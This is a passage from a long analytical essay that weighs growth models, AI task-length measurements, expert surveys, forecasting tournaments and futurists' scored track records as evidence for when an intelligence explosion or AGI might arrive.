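However, they were much too confident about the date. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years, since they were extrapolating "only 4 percent" beyond their last observation. That figure is right for calendar time, but in population they were extrapolating from three billion people to infinity. Their margin of error also assumed that the equation was right and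 covered only the uncertainty of its constants. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explanation with an adjustable version of the formula, shows that the data constrain the date only loosely, since a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster foresaw the end "not as a mystic does" but with "earnest and scholarly equations". Unlike most revelations, the equations led to a claim that later observers could check, though it could still be wrong.

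### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own model, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), fits about two million years of estimated world output with a series of exponential "modes" (hunting, farming and industry). Within each mode the economy doubles at a steady pace, so output stays finite. Each new mode grew about a hundred times faster than the last, and each multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over.

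This pattern gives a rough forecast. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so eight doublings, a 256-fold increase in output, take about 120 years. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as its predecessors did, it should end within roughly a century of its start. Hanson concluded that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

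Hanson's figures changed as he revised the work. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message to an email list, he expected a doubling time of one month to four years. In a 2008 article quoted by the economics website Econlib (2008), he expected growth to speed up 60 to 250 times, so that the economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors actually gives about three weeks to three months. A forecast that moves between days and years as it is revised can't be used for planning.

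The model's deeper weakness is its small sample. Three modes give only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and nobody measured world output during the first. The model also doesn't explain what causes a new mode. Hanson thinks AI is a plausible cause, but the output figures are not evidence for it. Still, the model is a useful challenge to the belief that growth will always stay at a few percent a year, because economists who extrapolated from the farming era would have missed the industrial revolution.

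### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman wanted to know whether chance events could soften the prediction of infinity. He wrote his model for Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its data run from 10,000 BCE, when about four million people produced perhaps $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion. Leaving out the technical details, the growth rate of output Y in the model is

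growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where s sets the overall pace and δ stands for wear and loss. The important number is B. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is greater than 0, a larger economy grows faster, and without the other terms it would reach infinity at a finite date. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and inventions. They carry forward, so that a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy to grow from in the next.

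In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then simulated thousands of futures starting from 2019. The median one reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Even with randomness included, the chance of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The precision of 2047 is misleading. Other reasonable choices of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060, and the same method applied to population gave 2175. His check against an older data series is more worrying. For a fair comparison, he stopped his own data in 2000, which gave a median of 2031, so adding the next nineteen years of data had made the date sixteen years later. The older series, also stopped in 2000, gave a median of 2022, which has already passed without an explosion.

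Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to earlier data and checking how likely the model made each later figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and output since 1990 has been low relative to them. If the model were right, the highs and lows would not cluster in this way. He concluded that the industrial revolution was a bigger break with the past than the model could allow for, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

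He does not expect infinite output, because real inventions take time to spread, people change their behavior, and the Earth receives limited energy. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and thinks AI is the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

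A good explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that richer parents started having fewer children, which is also largely why the population forecast failed. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more inventions. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that in the most plausible economic models, new ideas become harder to find, so growth speeds up only while extra output still produces extra people.

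AI could close it again. If machines can do the work of people, a company can turn output directly into more workers by buying more chips. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labor very effectively. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in assumptions can reverse this result. Suppose that machines alone produce output and that output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines. If α is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. If α is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth slows.

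The objection is right about infinite growth but matters less for a finite transformation. If a fixed share of output goes into new machines, the growth rate of the machine stock, K, is proportional to K^(α−1). After a thousandfold increase in machines, that rate would have risen by 41% if α is 1.05 and fallen by 29% if α is 0.95. In either case, the world would already have changed beyond recognition. Whether machines can replace nearly all labor matters far more than whether α is above or below 1.

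### Whether machine intelligence would grow like this

Population and output are indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion, which concerns the intelligence of AI systems themselves. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions behind such an explosion are far too strong. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that believers have not shown that self-improving machines, once they matched people, would quickly surpass them by several orders of magnitude. His case does not depend on denying that machines could match people.

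Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In Bostrom's much faster model in *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he cites the 1960 population formula as an example of what happens when people assume that fast growth will last.

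His most substantial objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen, and they made up for it with huge increases in money and staff.

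Walsh makes the same objection with a sum. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the last, with gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a system that improves itself forever never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at first.

Roodman replies that growth can accelerate even while ideas are getting harder to find, provided that the resources for finding them grow fast enough. Thorstad's own chip example gives an estimate of how fast that is. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 improved chips about three million times. If progress became eighteen times as hard over that range, each tenfold improvement made further progress only about 1.6 times as hard. At that rate, a feedback loop in AI would speed up if each tenfold improvement multiplied useful research effort by more than 1.6. The chip industry had no such loop because better chips didn't increase the number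 of human researchers, but better AI could increase the number of automated ones.

This doesn't prove that the loop would run away, because difficulty may rise faster in AI than it did in chips, and research needs more than thinking. Thorstad also argues that a process moves at the speed of its slowest part and that hardware runs into physical limits. An AI company with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips.

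Thorstad also questions what such models measure. Twenty-five doublings of hardware over fifty years amount to an increase by a factor of about 33 million, and he asks in what sense machines have become 33 million times more intelligent. Believers have no agreed answer. Their best response is probably to stop measuring intelligence on a general scale and instead forecast particular abilities, such as how much of AI research a system can do. Thorstad treats weaker economic claims about AI as a separate matter that deserves serious consideration.

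### How long a task AI systems can complete

The most widely used measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run AI systems on the same tasks. For each system, they fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may finish much sooner.

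METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR found a doubling time of about 196 days for all systems since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 4, 7 and 17, respectively.

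The forecast date depends heavily on which rate is used. Lengthening the horizon from 16 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, takes about seven doublings, or 1.7 years at the fastest rate and 3.7 at the slowest. Someone who sees the shorter doubling time as the start of a feedback loop will prefer the faster rate. But AI companies were also spending much more on chips and staff in those years, which could shorten the doubling time without any feedback. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, based on the task length at which systems succeed 80% of the time.

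The longest time horizons are the least certain. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. When a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, many different curves fit the results and give very different estimates of that length. The trend therefore becomes hard to measure as systems approach the long projects that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

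### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

AI now contributes to its own development, so Walsh's 2016 observation that every improvement in deep learning had come from human intelligence, not from the algorithms themselves, is no longer quite true. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise the work.

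These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them and acknowledged that its own models made the ratings for the 26% estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could become very large if the share approached 100%, but its size would then depend on the last few percent.

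In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked for acceleration in results instead, and read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. Such scores are better evidence than the amount of code that AI writes, because an intelligence explosion requires AI to make AI research more productive. But flat scores are still weak evidence against a later explosion, because a feedback loop that depends on automating nearly all of the work might have little effect until most of it was automated.

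Also in September 2026, a paper by more than twenty researchers, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, considered how soon this might happen. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it said some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Caution is warranted because a month of full-time work is about 160 hours, ten times the length at which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

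## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A growth model gives one modeler's date. Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask many informed people for dates or probabilities and combine their answers, in the hope that their errors will partly cancel. Errors cancel only if people are wrong in different directions. If nearly everyone in a field is too cautious, asking more of them gives a more precise average but doesn't correct the shared error.

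### Predictions already in print

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied dates that people had already published. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or, if the predictor gave probabilities, the year by which such AI was judged 50% likely. He had to use his judgment with phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline.

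The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. When two dates are that far apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so many of the predictors will be badly wrong whatever happens.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected this. Research on expert judgment suggests that people do best at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and people who predict human-level AI get no quick feedback. They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Managers can estimate fairly well how long a video game will take to make because it mostly takes work, but mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis because a proof needs a new idea. Some predictors treated AI as grind by assuming that it would arrive once computers matched the brain's power. They often gave no argument that the field already had all the ideas it needed, which left their predictions open to Popper's worry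 about forecasting knowledge.

A spreadsheet error produced the paper's most striking claim, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was justified, in which "expert authority" meant an appeal to expert judgment without further reasons. I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

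Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, 54% of predictions gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were more than 75 years ahead. The groups are small, but occupation seems to matter. One likely reason is that people who expect AGI soon, before they have any expertise in it, are more likely to choose to work on it.

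The correction does not affect another finding, that 34 of the 95 predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Cynics say that forecasters choose twenty years because it is soon enough to attract attention but late enough to avoid embarrassment. AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, later judged the evidence for the pattern weak and found little sign that a bias caused it. Even a guess of twenty years made without much thought can turn out to be right. Someone who gave that answer in 2012 was predicting 2032, which many forecasters today would consider reasonable.

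Some people also suspect that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, a pattern known as the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of it. If the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance. Fear of death may influence some individuals, but it doesn't explain the predictions in general.

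### Surveys of AI researchers

People with strong views are more likely to publish a prediction, so a collection of published dates may not reflect what the field believes. A survey can invite everyone in a defined group, although this only helps if enough of them answer. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. Bostrom relied on such surveys in his book *Superintelligence*. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that only 31% of those invited took part, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the survey's creators had run. People who consider the question silly probably ignored the survey.

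AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys, inviting researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the first three editions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the fourth, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For each of two wordings of the question, the table shows the year by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people.

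| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two questions are nearly equivalent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the answers differed by 69 years in 2023 and by 56 in 2024. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

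A subtler change to the question also had a large effect. The researchers asked half of the participants for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the probability at fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the 50% point for all tasks was 17 years ahead in the first group's answers and 34 years ahead in the second group's. People with a settled belief about the date would have given similar answers to either version, so many respondents were probably making up an estimate on the spot.

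The published year also depends on how analysts combine the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgment calls. Suppose half the respondents give a 90% chance by 2042 and the other half give 10%. The average for 2042 is 50%, though no respondent gave that probability. The published year can therefore look like a consensus when the field is split.

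The shift toward earlier dates is more informative than any single date, because each edition used much the same questions. The date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. But researchers had also dated 18 narrower milestones in 2016, and by 2023 the dates for 15 of them had moved later.

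The researchers surveyed in 2023 took the intelligence explosion seriously, but most did not expect it to be sudden. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Yet the median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession was only 10% two years after machines could do every task, and 60% after thirty years.

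They were also uncertain about the consequences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the 2024 average was 18%. Answers here also depend on how the question is worded. Portfolio cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write anything. These results are compatible, since someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would be misled about the field.

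Only about 10% of those invited answered the 2024 survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. This suggests that traits such as seniority had little effect on who answered, but people with particular opinions may still have been more likely to respond. The survey recruits from venues where AI companies publish less than they used to, so it probably underrepresents the people who build the most advanced systems. The answers were also 21 months old when the results came out.

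### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most AI researchers have no track record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought experts and "superforecasters" together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters had been among the most accurate participants in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds over several months.

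Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk in general. Months of paid argument hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts.

Nobody can score those forecasts until 2100, but the participants also answered questions about the next few years. The institute scored these answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a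 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question, where lower is better, are 0.95 and 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so this miss alone doesn't show that superforecasters are badly calibrated about AI. But across four questions about AI performance, including this one, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The four misses are not independent, because the unexpectedly rapid general improvement of language models could account for all of them. Anyone using such forecasts today still has to consider that language models could keep improving faster than forecasters expect.

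Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become cheap much faster than it did, for instance, so moving every technology forecast earlier would not have fixed the errors.

The institute also found no clear link between participants' near-term accuracy and their views on long-run risk. The tournament was a good measure of skill over three years, but neither side of the dispute about extinction by 2100 had a clearly better record, so their accuracy can't settle it.

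### Newer panels and moving dates

In its current project, the institute surveys experts repeatedly so that it can score more of their forecasts as time passes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public for comparison. The panel, known as LEAP, began with more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

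In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panelists about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median respondent gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In a separate 2026 report on AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters in the tournament also underestimated progress, which is a reason to think 2050 is more likely too late than too early.

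LEAP also includes questions about how society will respond, and one of them shows how much work it takes to make a claim resolvable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, shortly after that survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension resembled such a restriction but didn't count, because the models had already been released. A forecaster could have understood the politics well and still scored badly because of the question's wording.

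Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits them, gives much earlier dates for AGI. Grace and colleagues report that its median year fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In late July 2026 the site's combined forecast was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". The date for the first, stricter question had therefore moved slightly later while AI systems kept improving.

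A forecast should change when surprising news arrives, but not in a way the forecasters could have predicted. If forecasters in 2023 could have foreseen that they would soon favor 2031, they should already have said 2031. Their forecast fell by eight years in two years, which means that they got some large surprises or had been slow to take in what they already knew. The same is true of the thirteen-year jump in the AI Impacts survey.

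Much of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP may come from definitions. To count as the first general AI system on Metaculus, a single system must pass a long Turing test, do well on set exams and programming problems, and guide a robot in assembling a model car. These tests are demanding, but they do not require the system to outperform top lawyers and accountants at everything they do.

Without a fixed test, people may not agree on whether AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

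### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer far more questions than any human panel. Testing them on old questions is risky because their training data may contain the answers, so the better contests use questions about events that haven't happened yet. In Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

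The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench. In October 2025 it reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The models had already overtaken the general public. If they kept improving linearly, they would match superforecasters in about November 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the gap may well have closed.

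Machines that forecast well would make it easier to get good probabilities for next year's elections or next quarter's chip sales. But their forecasts of the Singularity would be as hard to trust as human ones, because people can check the skill of either kind of forecaster only on other questions.

### How far ahead the skill reaches

The best evidence that people can forecast world events at all comes from the tournaments that identified superforecasters, where most questions were resolved within about a year. In the Persuasion Tournament, many of the same people made forecasts about a fast-moving technology three years ahead and did badly.

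There is a little evidence about longer periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Forecasters can therefore show skill over decades, at least on slow-changing matters with many past cases, but superintelligence has no past cases and its supporters expect it to arrive fast.

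A well-run panel, especially if its users allow for its past tendency to underestimate AI, is probably more useful than any single expert on a question like "Will AI systems complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028?" A survey about the year of the Singularity mainly measures what AI researchers believe, which still has some value. If most of them thought machines could never match people, that would be a reason for doubt, but few do.

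### Why people with the same facts disagree

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is largely about how technology has developed through history and how it will go on developing. Months of discussion did not bring the experts together, which suggests that they weren't disagreeing because some lacked information. Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists claim near certainty, while strong skeptics reject long-range forecasts altogether. People who hold weaker versions of either position argue about probabilities and growth rates.

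Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster who specializes in growth curves, disagree about how to interpret the same data. Much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's research. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in it, arguing that each technology that levels off gives way to a better one, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so we can't tell from the data which of them is right. Kurzweil has said that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

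Modis's confidence in S-curves has also led him to a wrong forecast. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and predicted that use would level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. By contrast, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in the early 1900s and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Both men assumed that a pattern that had fitted many past cases would fit the next one.

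Fisher and Severini identify three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, if only by assumption. Can intelligence exist without biology, and would people recognize it? How far ahead is it reasonable to forecast? Will innovations outpace the obstacles to further progress, or the reverse? On the second question, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years, so a transformation in the 2040s could not appear in his results. Bostrom accepts the risks of looking further ahead, and such a transformation is central to his view.

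Survey respondents bring these assumptions to their answers. Fisher and Severini suspect that Singularity enthusiasts were overrepresented in the surveys Bostrom used, which would have made the enthusiasts' view of history look like a respectable probability estimate. They don't measure this, and their study analyzes what prominent people have written, not how survey respondents think. But their account fits the tournament well. Superforecasters tend to start from how rarely the world changes drastically, while many AI experts start from how quickly their own field is changing, and no fact about 2022 could show which starting point was right.

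They go too far in claiming that science cannot prove the answer to any of the three questions. Whether intelligence requires biology may be partly a matter of definition, but a machine that does the work of a research laboratory would transform society whether or not philosophers called it intelligent. The question about innovations and obstacles can also be studied in particular fields. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and economists could check whether it stops falling as AI takes over more of the research.

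## The scored records of individual futurists

Modis's wrong forecast for internet use is weak evidence about his skill because it is only one prediction. A long list of dated predictions is better evidence, and Kurzweil, an American inventor, has published one of the longest. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He and several other people have since scored his predictions, and the share they count as correct ranges from 7% to 94%.

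### Kurzweil marked by himself and by others

Kurzweil's own counts give the highest accuracy figures. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book and marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, a figure he still quoted in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another of his counts, which included only 108 predictions from the same book. He marked 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total.

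Stuart Armstrong, who had studied published predictions of when AI would arrive with Sotala, wanted people other than Kurzweil to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about futurology. Eighteen people signed up, and nine marked the statements, each in a different random order, on a five-point scale from true to false with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, from a website where volunteers collect points for good deeds, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record.

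The predictions for 2019 did much worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers judged 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they judged false. The predictions about virtual reality lowered the score most. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to fool a person into thinking the caller was in the room.

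Perhaps Kurzweil's predictions are mostly right but too early. Armstrong mentions a suggestion that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019, and some of Armstrong's readers wondered whether everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil thinks. In 2005, Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045. A ten-year delay would move it to 2055, and doubling the wait would move it to 2085. But most of these predictions, once true, stay true, so almost any optimist about technology will eventually look right if judges allow enough extra time.

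Kurzweil's lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed a range of futurists in 2022. Luu found that 7% of the predictions on Wikipedia's list for Kurzweil had come true. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who founded a school with Kurzweil, had cited the same list when praising his accuracy.

### One prediction, two fair judges

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marks this correct, citing phones kept in shirt pockets, iPods worn on runners' sleeves, hearing aids that contained computers, and a jacket one company sold with 18 pockets for gadgets. A critic he quotes marked it false.

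A judge could reasonably mark this prediction true or false. It was true if a personal computer is any programmable device that serves one person and "commonly" means that such devices are easy to find. It was false if a personal computer is what most people meant by the phrase in 1999 and "embedded" means built in, not just carried in a pocket, because hardly anyone in 2009 wore a computer in a ring. Another judge might call it weakly true because computers did come in many shapes and sizes. A judge today who ignored the missed date would be more generous, since many people now wear smartwatches.

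Some of the marks Kurzweil gave himself are harder to defend. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after counting the printer on a person's desk, and added that multicore chips would soon push the number past twelve. One of Armstrong's readers objected that a multicore chip is still one computer.

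Late predictions pose a different problem, because when a quantity grows exponentially, a small error in the date means a large error in the amount. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012. He considered his prediction a few years off, while a critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong". In late 2010, the fastest computer in the world ran at only about an eighth of the speed he had predicted for the year before.

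The score also depends on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The prediction therefore scored 50%, although its only interesting part failed. Counting several claims as one prediction can lower the score. If a futurist gets 70% of single claims right and the claims are independent, a judge who groups them in threes and requires all three to be right would give a score of 0.7³, or 34%. A reader who held Kurzweil to that stricter standard put him at 10% to 20%.

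Honest judges can also get the facts wrong. Volunteers may not know that a new product exists, and Kurzweil may think that a product he has seen demonstrated is in wide use. One of Armstrong's readers suggested testing for such errors by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many marks they changed. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

### Three science-fiction writers

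Kurzweil is famous for his predictions, so his record may not be typical. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky wanted futurists who had not been selected for being right. Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which funded Roodman's growth model. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and he paid the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions.

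Arb's staff gathered about a third of the three men's nonfiction (essays, books and interviews) and searched it for predictions about technology. Paid workers helped mark each one right, wrong, or ambiguous. Most predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. The scorers also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no trend at the time pointed to. The table leaves out ambiguous cases and predictions for less than thirty years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "economy and culture" covers claims about how technology would affect either.

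| Writer | All | What technology could do | Economy and culture | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

The ambiguous cases make a real difference. If they count as misses, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%.

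Asimov's successes are the most impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed trip, and that people would read documents and passages from books on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions had to be right.

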